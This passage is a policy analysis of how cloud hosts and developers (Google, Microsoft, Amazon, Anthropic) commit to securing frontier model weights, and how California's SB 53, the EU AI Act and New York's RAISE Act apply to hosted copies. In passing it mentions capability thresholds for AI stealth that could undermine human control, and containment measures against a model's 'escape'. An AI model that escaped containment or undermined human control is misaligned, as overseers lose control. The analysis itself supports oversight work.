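| Weapons TCL | Helps the same attackers cause significant harm | None specified |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Might significantly undermine human control | None specified |

Version 3.1 came out on 17 April 2026, after versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest on Google's list in late September. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against both the tracked and the critical levels, so version 3.1 is probably still in force.

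The security levels follow RAND's scale, but Google adopts only RAND's goals for each level, not the measures RAND lists. Google's Level 3 therefore doesn't automatically include the supply-chain security in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

Google created Level 2+, which starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google's examples of the extra measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, tests that simulate well-resourced attackers, and a round-the-clock response team. Version 3.0 recommended plain SL2 for the same three thresholds.

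Unlike Anthropic in May 2025, Google does not exclude insiders who have access to the systems that process weights. In that respect, Level 2+ is more ambitious than the ASL-3 standard. But Google says only that Level 2+ "may include" the measures it lists, and the list omits the measure most relevant to Northgate's technician, which is preventing "unilateral access" so that one person cannot reach the weights alone. Google first mentions that as a possible measure at Level 3. Isolating the weights and strengthening data-centre security appear only at Level 4.

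Google's reasons for stopping at Level 2+ vary in strength. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. But a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to such people or post them online. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It thinks defenders could adapt after a theft, partly by using AI themselves, and that stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much.

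### What "recommend" commits Google to

Google says it will apply its process for reducing misuse to any model that reaches a threshold. It is more cautious about security, where it says "we recommend a security level for each CCL" (critical capability level) and describes that level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". Google is part of that field, but its recommendation is not quite a promise about its own models.

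The nearest thing to a commitment is Google's rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable. If a model has reached a critical capability level, Google will accept the risk of developing or deploying it further only if the weights have the recommended security, or if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google can therefore depart from the recommended level on its own judgement. Its examples of what might justify this include existing security that matches that of other models with similar abilities, and benefits of releasing the weights openly that outweigh the risks.

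Under the comparison with other models, Google could lower its security to match that of a rival that guarded an equally dangerous model badly, and call the result adequate. Google doesn't have to announce the change or remain more protective than the rival, whereas OpenAI must do both when it lowers its safeguards.

The rule became slightly firmer in 2026. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google would accept the risk if, "for example", the conditions were met, which left room for other grounds. Version 3.1 dropped "for example". Like OpenAI's security controls, the rule also applies during model development, whereas Google requires most of its misuse safeguards only for release to outsiders.

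Google's strongest statement about other developers concerns Level 4, which it says "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It also says of all its recommended levels that they will be effective only if every frontier developer adopts them, and will otherwise have limited social value. Google never says it will wait for the others, so this isn't strictly a condition, but Google could cite it if it decided not to adopt the levels alone. Unlike Anthropic's rewritten policy, Google's framework doesn't clearly separate the security Google would provide regardless of its rivals from the security it recommends for everyone.

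Levels 3 and 4 probably didn't apply to Google's models in late 2026. In one of its headings, the Gemini 4 Argon report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which suggests that Google doesn't think it has reached the acceleration threshold. For now, Level 2+ is probably the highest level the framework recommends for any Gemini model.

### Gemini in customers' buildings

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud for customers who want to keep their data on their own premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two forms. The air-gapped form runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside connection. The connected form runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software. Google Cloud says an installation can be as small as a single server.

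Both the connected and air-gapped forms can run Gemini. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro among the models the product supported in August 2025. By April 2026 Google, which already supported air-gapped customers, was offering its latest Flash models to connected customers as a preview.

An air-gapped machine cannot send a customer's questions to a Google data centre, so the model's weights have to be moved onto the machine. Google also describes the connected version as running Gemini within the customer's own perimeter.

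Cirrascale, an outside cloud provider, sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud in connected and air-gapped forms. Its chief executive, in remarks that longform.social reposted, said that protecting the model mattered most to Google, which therefore needs it delivered through confidential computing. He said the machine holds the model in memory, never on a hard drive, and shuts off if someone tampers with it, which erases the model. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* adds that the customer cannot extract or inspect the weights. To update the model, the customer briefly connects the machine to Google over a private link, or Cirrascale replaces the server.

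These are a seller's descriptions of its own product, and the claim that the model exists only in memory is puzzling. Memory normally loses its contents without power, so a replacement server that arrives with a new model must either store the weights in some other form during shipping or receive them after it is switched on. An encrypted copy on a disk would be an ordinary solution, but it would contradict the claim.

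The claim that physical possession of the server gives no access to the weights is also hard to reconcile with the physical attacks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed as a remaining risk of confidential computing. The size of the weights is less of an obstacle here too, because a thief in the customer's building could take the whole server and work on it elsewhere. The security of the weights would then depend almost entirely on encryption and tamper protection.

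The framework's wording arguably covers copies of Gemini that run on customers' premises. Google describes security measures as preventing "unauthorized actors" from stealing or modifying the weights, and it does not limit those measures to its own buildings. A customer who pays to use Gemini has no permission to copy it. The framework also defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, such as a bank that runs Gemini on site.

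The practical parts of the framework fit less well. Google says it protects weights with its "common security infrastructure" and tests "security infrastructure at Google", but neither phrase naturally describes hardware in a bank's basement. The examples for Level 2+ include background checks for people with sensitive access, but it is unclear whether these would cover the bank's guards and engineers. Google could reply that they have no sensitive access because they can never see the decrypted weights. If the technology works as Cirrascale describes, that answer is reasonable, and the technology offers better protection than a contract that only forbids copying.

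Moving a model to a customer's building also doesn't clearly trigger a new assessment. Google assesses a frontier model before its first external deployment, then again if a later version is substantially more capable. Moving a model to a less secure place doesn't change its capabilities. Google does consider the scope of a deployment when it judges the risk of misuse, and it treats small, private deployments as potentially safer. A single air-gapped server is small and private, but Google can't remotely monitor the conversations on it or close an abusive account.

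The security levels apply only to models that have reached a CCL. Under the framework, Google accepts the risk of any other model without requiring any particular security. A Flash model in a customer's building may well fall into this group. Cirrascale's account suggests that Google protects such copies anyway, perhaps mainly for commercial reasons.

### Apple's models and Gemini

Most of the evidence suggests that Google's work with Apple is not a second case of Gemini weights leaving Google. In June 2026 Apple introduced five models that it had "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple designed four of them for its own chips. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is the most capable server model and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

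Apple says, loosely, that it drew on the technologies behind Gemini. Clubic's *Apple a ses propres modèles d'IA, mais Google fournit la puissance* (2026) reports that Apple trained its cloud model on Gemini's outputs. Training on outputs can transfer some of a model's abilities without transferring its weights, which are what Google's security levels cover. MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* reports that Apple executives said the new version of Apple's voice assistant, Siri, doesn't use the model infrastructure that serves Google's own customers.

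None of this rules out a transfer. Apple says its five models shared "a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but doesn't identify it. If it was a Gemini model, Google's framework might treat Apple's models as versions of Gemini, because it counts versions as one model when their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run. Some of those versions would then be on Apple customers' phones. Training on Gemini's outputs seems the simpler explanation, and there is no public evidence that Apple holds Gemini's weights.

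In the documented case, Apple's weights moved onto Google's machines. Apple runs AFM 3 Cloud Pro through Private Cloud Compute, a system it built so that nobody, including Apple, can read users' requests. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps complete control of the software and that its devices will trust only software it has cryptographically approved. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, it also requires proof from at least two independent vendors that the software is genuine, so a flaw in one vendor's hardware should not defeat the check.

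Apple designed these protections for users' data and makes no separate promise about its model's weights. But the weights must be in the same machines' memory while the model generates a response, so a rule denying Google's administrators special access to a running machine should also make the weights harder for them to copy. An analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable with Google Cloud* saw the arrangement as an attempt to replace trust in the cloud provider with guarantees in the system's design.

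So Google can accept strict technical limits on its access when a large enough customer asks. Apple was introducing the protections gradually over the summer of 2026, and a smaller developer might have less bargaining power. But it is now harder to argue that a tenant must simply trust its host's administrators.

### Claude on Google's cloud

Google's framework doesn't cover Claude. Google assesses risks that could come from "our models", and its glossary defines a frontier model partly by comparison with "other Google models". The framework has no process for deciding whether Claude has reached a CCL, so it doesn't recommend a security level for Claude's weights. The same is true of Apple's model, unless it turns out to be a version of Gemini.

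Claude may still benefit from the framework in practice. If Google hires an insider-risk team to protect Gemini, the team might also notice a technician who copies Claude. Google's shared infrastructure presumably protects many of its customers as well as its own models. But Google could withdraw any such benefit without departing from the framework.

Extending the framework to Claude word for word would also leave out the attacker who worried Habryka most, a Google executive who authorises the theft of the model. Google's security levels are meant to keep out people Google has not authorised, which makes sense for Gemini because Google can't steal its own model. But a security team may be poorly placed to stop an executive it reports to from stealing Claude. A host's promise about a competitor's weights would need to restrict the host itself, as Apple's system tries to do.

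### What being one's own host solves

Suppose Larkspur bought Northgate. The technician who copied the weights would then be Larkspur's employee and clearly an insider. Larkspur could read the access logs, require two people to approve each login and dismiss anyone who broke the rule, without negotiating a contract. Its published promise would also apply directly to the company that runs the machines.

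Google is roughly in this position when Gemini runs in its own data centres. The latest version of the framework makes this clearer by referring to "Google" where earlier versions referred to Google DeepMind. Google Cloud is part of Google, so it can't easily treat the framework as someone else's promise.

But the purchase would also remove a check on Northgate. As a customer, Larkspur had a commercial reason to look for weaknesses at Northgate, and it could sue if Northgate broke their contract. After the purchase, the people who find a weakness in a data centre would report to the same chief executive as the people who would have to pay for the repair. If the repair would slow down maintenance or upset paying customers, the security team may be overruled, and outsiders may never learn about the disagreement.

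Google's framework provides little outside check on its security commitments. Google reviews at least once a year whether it has followed the framework, and its "appropriate corporate governance bodies" look at the result, but it doesn't promise to publish the findings. If a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) poses a material risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with, Google aims to share relevant information with governments where it thinks this would help. Neither procedure gives an outsider the right to inspect a data centre or make Google fix problems there.

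### Criticism of version 3.1

The most detailed outside review is *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI's team writing in a personal capacity. The reviewer considered the update a meaningful improvement and particularly welcomed Level 2+, because AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious threat. The reviewer also approved of Google keeping a single framework. This can matter because separate documents can differ. OpenAI, for example, left its supplier-vetting duty out of the document it wrote for regulators.

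The reviewer describes Google as committing to the higher security standard, but in the text Google recommends the standard and can accept something else. Google gave the change little publicity. It announced version 3.1 in a short note added to an older blog post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), and the note mentions the tracked levels but not the stronger security.

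The review mainly criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. In the new governance section, which is three sentences long, Google says it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has procedures for escalating problems. The reviewer objected that the section doesn't identify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. This is a bigger problem for a company that hosts its own models. When Anthropic and Amazon disagree about security, they have separate lawyers and a contract to consult, whereas Google DeepMind and Google Cloud have to settle a disagreement inside Google, through a process the framework doesn't describe.

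The reviewer also wanted Google to specify when it would consult outside experts and what it would show them, and suggested that it publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) nevertheless ranked Google DeepMind in the top three overall, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Gemini 4 Argon report partly meets the reviewer's request. It is long and detailed, with sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But that testing covers what the model can do, and the chapter on "Safety and Security Mitigations" has no heading for the security of the weights. Its headings cover training, safeguards during use, account monitoring, control of the AI system and trusted access for selected users.

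## What Microsoft and Amazon promise as hosts

A cloud host could fill a gap in the developer's promise. If Microsoft publicly promised to protect every advanced model on its machines, that would cover Claude on Azure however Anthropic worded its own policy. Microsoft and Amazon have both published safety frameworks, but they wrote them as developers. Neither framework requires a particular level of security for another company's weights, although Amazon describes practices across its whole cloud that probably protect them anyway.

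### Which models Microsoft covers

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, any model that must undergo a screening test called a leading indicator assessment also receives "robust baseline security protection". Microsoft runs the test on "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and gives European, Californian and New York laws as examples.

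The rest of the document suggests that this sentence covers only Microsoft's own models, although its literal wording also includes Claude. California's law gives Anthropic duties for its frontier models, and the sentence doesn't require Microsoft to be the developer. But Microsoft runs the test during pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, and at three later points, which it couldn't do for a model that Anthropic trains. It also writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning development of Microsoft's own models.

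Microsoft runs the test on a model built by others only when it "substantially fine-tunes" that model, meaning that it trains the model further with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

This default can lower the threshold a lot. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model. If Microsoft knew this figure, the framework would cover its own version only after more than 10^26 further operations. If the developer kept the figure secret, the threshold would be 30 times lower.

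The exception is most relevant to OpenAI, because Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and could build on them. The framework would then cover Microsoft's new version, but not the unmodified GPT-6 Astra that Microsoft hosts for customers, even if both sets of weights were stored in the same building. Fine-tuning by a customer doesn't trigger the exception either.

Microsoft also has a broader AI governance programme for models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft". If that phrase includes models that Microsoft deploys but didn't develop, the programme covers some hosted models. But Microsoft's description of the programme doesn't include the framework's measures for protecting weights.

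### What Microsoft promises for weights

Microsoft rates a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. For a high-risk model, it promises security that is "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". Its examples include encrypting the weights, using several layers of defence, and having testers simulate attempts to steal the weights. It also lets only core research, safety and security teams access the weights of its most capable models.

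Microsoft's commitments for the critical level are less developed. It promises its strongest safeguards but writes that security practices need further work before they can protect such models effectively. It expects the requirements to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It also uses RAND's scale as a benchmark for "unreleased model weights", the same ambiguous phrase as in the 2024 Seoul pledge, but doesn't commit to a particular RAND level.

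As at Google, some of this protection probably reaches hosted models in practice, because Microsoft secures its own models partly through the infrastructure they run on. The access rule, however, leaves the weights open to Microsoft's core researchers. That makes sense for a Microsoft model but would be a poor fit for Claude, because those researchers work for a competitor of Anthropic.

### What Amazon promises

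Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year, but no later version seems to have appeared. The framework's scope is clearer than Microsoft's. Amazon's stated aim is to ensure that "frontier models developed by Amazon do not expose critical capabilities", and the main deployment commitment also uses the words "developed by Amazon". Claude and GPT-6 Astra are therefore outside the framework when they run on Bedrock.

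In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an October 2025 submission to a voluntary G7 scheme, Amazon describes itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI, but it applies its safety framework to its own Nova models.

Amazon sets one critical threshold for each of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. When an Amazon model reaches a threshold, the company will apply measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights and won't deploy the model until its safeguards are adequate. The practices it lists include isolated networks, encrypted storage, and hardware security tokens for engineers who work with the model. Amazon doesn't specify which attackers these measures should stop.

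An appendix describes security across Amazon and AWS, and most of it isn't limited to Amazon's own models. For example, Amazon writes that every AWS machine with AI chips that trains or runs models uses Nitro, a system Amazon designed to keep its own operators out. Only screened staff in particular jobs can enter a data centre. Anyone who doesn't work there daily needs a business reason and gets temporary access for a specific task. Amazon keeps the entry records for at least ten years.

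If these descriptions are accurate, Northgate's technician would have found the theft harder at Amazon. The people who build and run Amazon's data centres can't log in to the software on the machines, and engineers have privileged access only to services they build or operate. Someone who repairs a server running Claude therefore shouldn't have an administrator account on it.

The main remaining risk is from the engineers who run Bedrock. Amazon lists several services whose machines no longer allow any human access. Bedrock isn't on the list, though the list may be incomplete. For other services, Amazon gives its operators tools that carry out pre-approved tasks without direct access. In an emergency, an engineer may still get direct access, after checks and with every action logged. These controls would deter many thieves, but they don't address Habryka's worry about a theft that executives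 approve, because Amazon keeps the logs.

The appendix also summarizes "existing baseline security controls" without promising to keep them, so Amazon could relax one for hosted models without departing from the framework. Amazon presents these controls as a base for the more advanced security it is designing for models at its critical thresholds, but the framework promises that extra security only for Amazon's own models.

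### A Claude model on each cloud

Suppose Anthropic puts the same Claude model on Azure and Bedrock, and the model needs ASL-3 security. Microsoft's framework doesn't require Microsoft to assess the model, so the model never gets a risk rating that would call for stronger security. Amazon's measures apply only once "an Amazon model" reaches a threshold. Neither host's framework requires ASL-3 security, or any equivalent, for Claude.

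Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks don't require them to provide the equivalent controls that Anthropic described in May 2025. If they have that duty, it most likely comes from a contract.

Extending the two frameworks to every hosted model would not fully solve the problem, because the hosts' thresholds and security goals differ from Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (May 2025) | Microsoft's high-risk level | Amazon's critical threshold |
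|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons ability that triggers it | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help for a medium-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon, or for an expert with a new one | Enough expert-level instruction for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Attackers it should stop | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, some insiders and untargeted state programmes | Most cybercrime groups and insider threats | Not specified |
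| Applies to Claude on the host's cloud | Yes | No | No |

Microsoft would probably rate the Claude model as high-risk, since its example of a medium-skilled person is someone with a science or engineering education, much like Anthropic's. The resulting security would be weaker than ASL-3 in that Microsoft doesn't mention corporate espionage teams or states, but possibly stronger in that it has no counterpart to Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders.

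Amazon's threshold is harder to reach than the one for ASL-3. For ASL-3, it was enough that Anthropic couldn't rule out significant help, whereas Amazon's threshold requires the model to enable a non-expert to succeed reliably. So a Claude model could need ASL-3 security without triggering Amazon's measures.

A host could avoid this mismatch, without testing the model itself, by promising to give hosted weights whatever security the developer's framework requires. But its customers would then set its security costs, and developers revise their frameworks often. A company like Amazon would understandably prefer to negotiate a fixed standard and a price with each developer.

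### What outside comparisons examine

METR's December 2025 comparison lists both Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that address weight security, and quotes the companies' passages on it together. The passages range from Amazon's detailed list of controls to a single sentence from the chipmaker Nvidia, which promises to restrict access to "essential personnel" and have "rigorous security protocols".

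Only Anthropic's passage deals explicitly with copies in a partner's environment, and Anthropic dropped that clause two months later. Magic, which develops coding models, comes closest among the others. It says its safeguards against misuse generally depend on its models being "securely in our possession", but the passage doesn't specify whether a model on a rented machine meets that condition.

METR also lists Microsoft, but not Amazon, among the companies with conditions for halting development, though this affects Amazon's own models more than Claude.

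METR describes policies without grading them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer edition, July 2026) grades nine developers, but not Microsoft or Amazon. The institute writes that it "cannot assess" what companies invest in cybersecurity to protect model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Its reviewers did see summaries of developers' security promises, such as the security levels Google recommends. A grade can therefore reflect a developer's promises, but it is not evidence that the developer or its hosts have kept them.

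SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, last updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It explains its method in a paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve companies on 65 criteria. Unlike the institute, SaferAI rates both Microsoft and Amazon, giving each 18% overall, compared with 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI.

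The ranking changes for what the paper calls containment measures, the security controls that should prevent the theft or escape of a model:

| Company | Containment score |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% |
| Microsoft | 49% |
| Anthropic | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Meta | 10% |
| xAI | 0% |
| Naver | 0% |

Stelling and colleagues scored only what each company wrote in its framework, and checked whether the commitments were present, not whether they were good. The scores therefore don't show that Claude is safer on Amazon's machines than on Anthropic's own. Amazon came first largely because it described its infrastructure in nearly three pages of detail. Results also depend heavily on the method. METR counts xAI as addressing weight security because xAI claims to have adequate standards, while SaferAI gives it zero because it doesn't explain what those standards are.

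Amazon also scored 50%, the highest mark, for proof that its security is sufficient, because it uses mathematical methods to check that some critical software works as intended. But only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit, 25% each, for planning to have outsiders verify that their security meets the required threshold. Although Amazon cites outside reviews of Nitro's design, a sound design for one system doesn't establish that a particular model's weights are secure enough.

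In their discussion of containment, Stelling and colleagues treat each company as the developer of its own models and don't separately examine copies it hosts for others. Anthropic's 40% score is for its May 2025 policy, which still had the clause on third-party environments.

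## Whether the law makes these promises binding

Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks don't cover Claude, and a company can usually rewrite its own framework. California and the European Union now limit developers' freedom to do so, and New York will too from 1 January 2027. These laws apply to the company that trained the model or put it on the market. They don't require a host that only runs someone else's model to protect the weights, although the developer may be responsible for what happens on the host's premises.

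### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

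A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties". Because this wording covers both kinds of party, whether Northgate's technician counts as an insider is mostly irrelevant in California.

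The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum level of security, so a specific promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. If Larkspur's framework says that two people must approve any access to the weights at every host, the state can check whether they did, but it can check little if the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards". Larkspur can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

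Whether a promise is legally binding also depends on which document the developer has designated as its framework. OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework, which omits the company's duty to vet suppliers. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal compliance, so a breach of that policy is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

### Whether a model on sale is "unreleased"

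SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The best argument for a narrow reading is that another part of the Act requires a developer to publish a report that includes a new model's "release date" when it deploys the model. Claude Fable 5.1 has a release date, so its weights are arguably no longer unreleased, and the clause would protect them only until launch.

But the clause refers to unreleased *weights*, and Anthropic has offered Fable 5.1 as a service without ever releasing its weights. If the legislature had meant to exclude every model on sale, it could have used "deploy", which the Act defines as making a model available to others. Excluding those models would also defeat much of the clause's purpose, because a thief who takes the weights a week after launch can do as much damage as one who takes them a week before. The Act requires courts to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes.

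The bill's history clarifies this only slightly. A California State Senate press release from the bill's author says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and the 2024 Seoul pledge refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", nearly the same phrase as the bill's. But the pledge is just as ambiguous.

The broader reading is probably right, so the clause most likely covers a model that a developer sells through a cloud but never publishes. The choice of reading may matter less than it seems, because "unreleased" only affects what a framework must discuss, while the duty to comply applies to the whole framework. OpenAI promises in its framework to protect model weights in general, so it must keep that promise for the copies on Azure and Bedrock whatever "unreleased" means.

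### Whether a host counts as a developer

Running a model doesn't make a company a frontier developer under SB 53. On the most natural reading, neither does renting out the machines for training, because the tenant, not the host, trains the model.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft may all be frontier developers because of models they trained themselves. Even then, each one's framework only has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", which wouldn't include Claude.

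Fine-tuning is a possible exception. The Act adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so a host that modified a large model might become the developer of the new version. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's similar law applies to them. This is a practical question for Microsoft, which could build on OpenAI's models under its licence.

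### How California enforces the Act

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Customers, rivals and members of the public can't bring a case under the Act.

The Attorney General might not learn of a theft, either. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If Northgate's technician sold the weights and nobody had been hurt yet, Larkspur wouldn't have to report the theft.

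The Act's whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They forbid a frontier developer from punishing its safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the Act, and let those staff sue if it does. Northgate's engineers are better placed than Larkspur's to notice a weakness in Northgate's data centre, but the rules wouldn't protect them from retaliation by Northgate unless it was also a frontier developer. California's general whistleblower law might still protect them.

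### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider is, broadly, a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Amazon sells Claude under Anthropic's name, so Anthropic is most likely the provider of the copies on Bedrock.

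Article 55 of the Act requires the provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". It doesn't limit this duty to infrastructure the provider owns, so on a plain reading Anthropic's duty extends to an Amazon data centre that runs Claude.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As with the Seoul pledge, the hosts' signatures do little to protect Claude, because each signatory's commitments concern its own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

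The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's security rules. The rules use the phrase "unreleased model parameters", whose meaning is fairly clear here because a signatory must protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Selling a model through Bedrock meets neither condition, so the signatory must still protect it. However, the rules exempt any model less capable than one the public can download, which could remove some older Claude models on Azure from the Code's protection.

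Each signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers it plans to stop. These must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This requirement resembles RAND's SL3. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows developers how they might follow the Code, uses SL3 for one of its sample risk levels, though the Code doesn't prescribe a RAND level.

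The goal must also include insider threats, which the Code defines as hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources". Its examples are senior managers, disgruntled employees and infiltrators from industrial espionage operations. This definition is close to Holden Karnofsky's view that access makes someone an insider, whoever employs them. But Karnofsky was explaining an exclusion from Anthropic's policy, whereas the Code requires protection against insiders, so a broad definition strengthens the duty.

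A signatory would gain little by replying that "organisational" means its own organisation and that Northgate's technician is an outsider. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", and a host's administrators are an obvious candidate.

### What the Code requires at a host

The Code's security measures don't mention cloud hosts or require a signatory to put particular terms in a hosting contract, but some of the measures would be difficult to carry out without such terms. For example, a signatory has to keep a secure register that accounts for "all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". Anthropic would apparently depend on Amazon to tell it where the copies on Bedrock are.

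The Code also requires signatories to restrict data centre entry to people who need it and to inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people or devices. A signatory may replace a listed measure only if the substitute achieves the same objective and the signatory justifies it to the regulator. Amazon's ownership of a data centre wouldn't excuse Anthropic from these requirements, though Anthropic could presumably meet them by relying on Amazon's entry controls and an independent audit of those controls.

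The background-check rule is weaker for hosts. It covers "employees and contractors" who might get access to the weights, which could include a host's staff. But its stated aim is to stop hostile people from getting work-related access "with the Signatory", so it probably doesn't cover a technician hired by Northgate.

The regulator can see much more than the public. Before a model goes on sale, the signatory must normally give the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, a report on its Security Goal and all its security measures. The signatory can redact the report only where national security law requires it. Anthropic can cite a contract with a third party to withhold a passage from its public Risk Reports, but the Code has no such exception for reports to the AI Office, apart from some protection for confidential reports by outside reviewers.

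Signatories also have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody is injured. They have five days from when they become aware of their model's involvement, so a host can delay the report indefinitely by not telling them about the breach.

### When EU enforcement began

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for these models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and order a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which might worry a developer more than the fine.

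The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice, so a developer whose host has weak security would probably get questions before a penalty. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand documents as the first of three escalating powers, and notes that incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines. The AI Office could presumably use this power to ask Anthropic for the security terms of its contract with Amazon. These powers apply to providers, so the AI Office can't use them to order Amazon, as a host, to fix a fault in how it stores Claude.

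### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The final version copies most of SB 53. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers cybersecurity practices to secure "unreleased model weights", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so the same ambiguity exists in both states. A frontier developer is again a person who has trained a frontier model, which excludes a company that only hosts one. The Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", which would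 include a copy in a New York data centre, but the duties still belong to the developer.

The amendments removed provisions that could have helped reveal problems at hosts. The original law required a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The auditor might have asked how the developer secured hosted copies of its models. The original law also protected contractors and subcontractors who reported safety concerns, and these might have included a host's engineers.

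New York is stricter than California in other ways. It allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the definition in the New York State Senate's text, like California's, includes the theft of model weights only when it has certain results. Both states require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

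A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and Davis Polk notes that the Attorney General can enforce parts of it. The office can also make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps use this power to make developers disclose where their weights are and what they require of each host. California's agencies have no comparable authority.

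| | SB 53 (California) | AI Act and Code (EU) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must protect the weights | Large frontier developer | Provider of the model | Large frontier developer |
| Does it cover hosted copies? | Probably | Yes, on a plain reading | Probably |
| Does it require terms in the host's contract? | No | Not expressly, but some measures are hard to meet without them | No |
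| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days, if someone has died or been injured | 5 days, under the Code | 72 hours, under a definition like California's |
| Who enforces the security duties | Attorney General | European Commission | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million, then $3 million |

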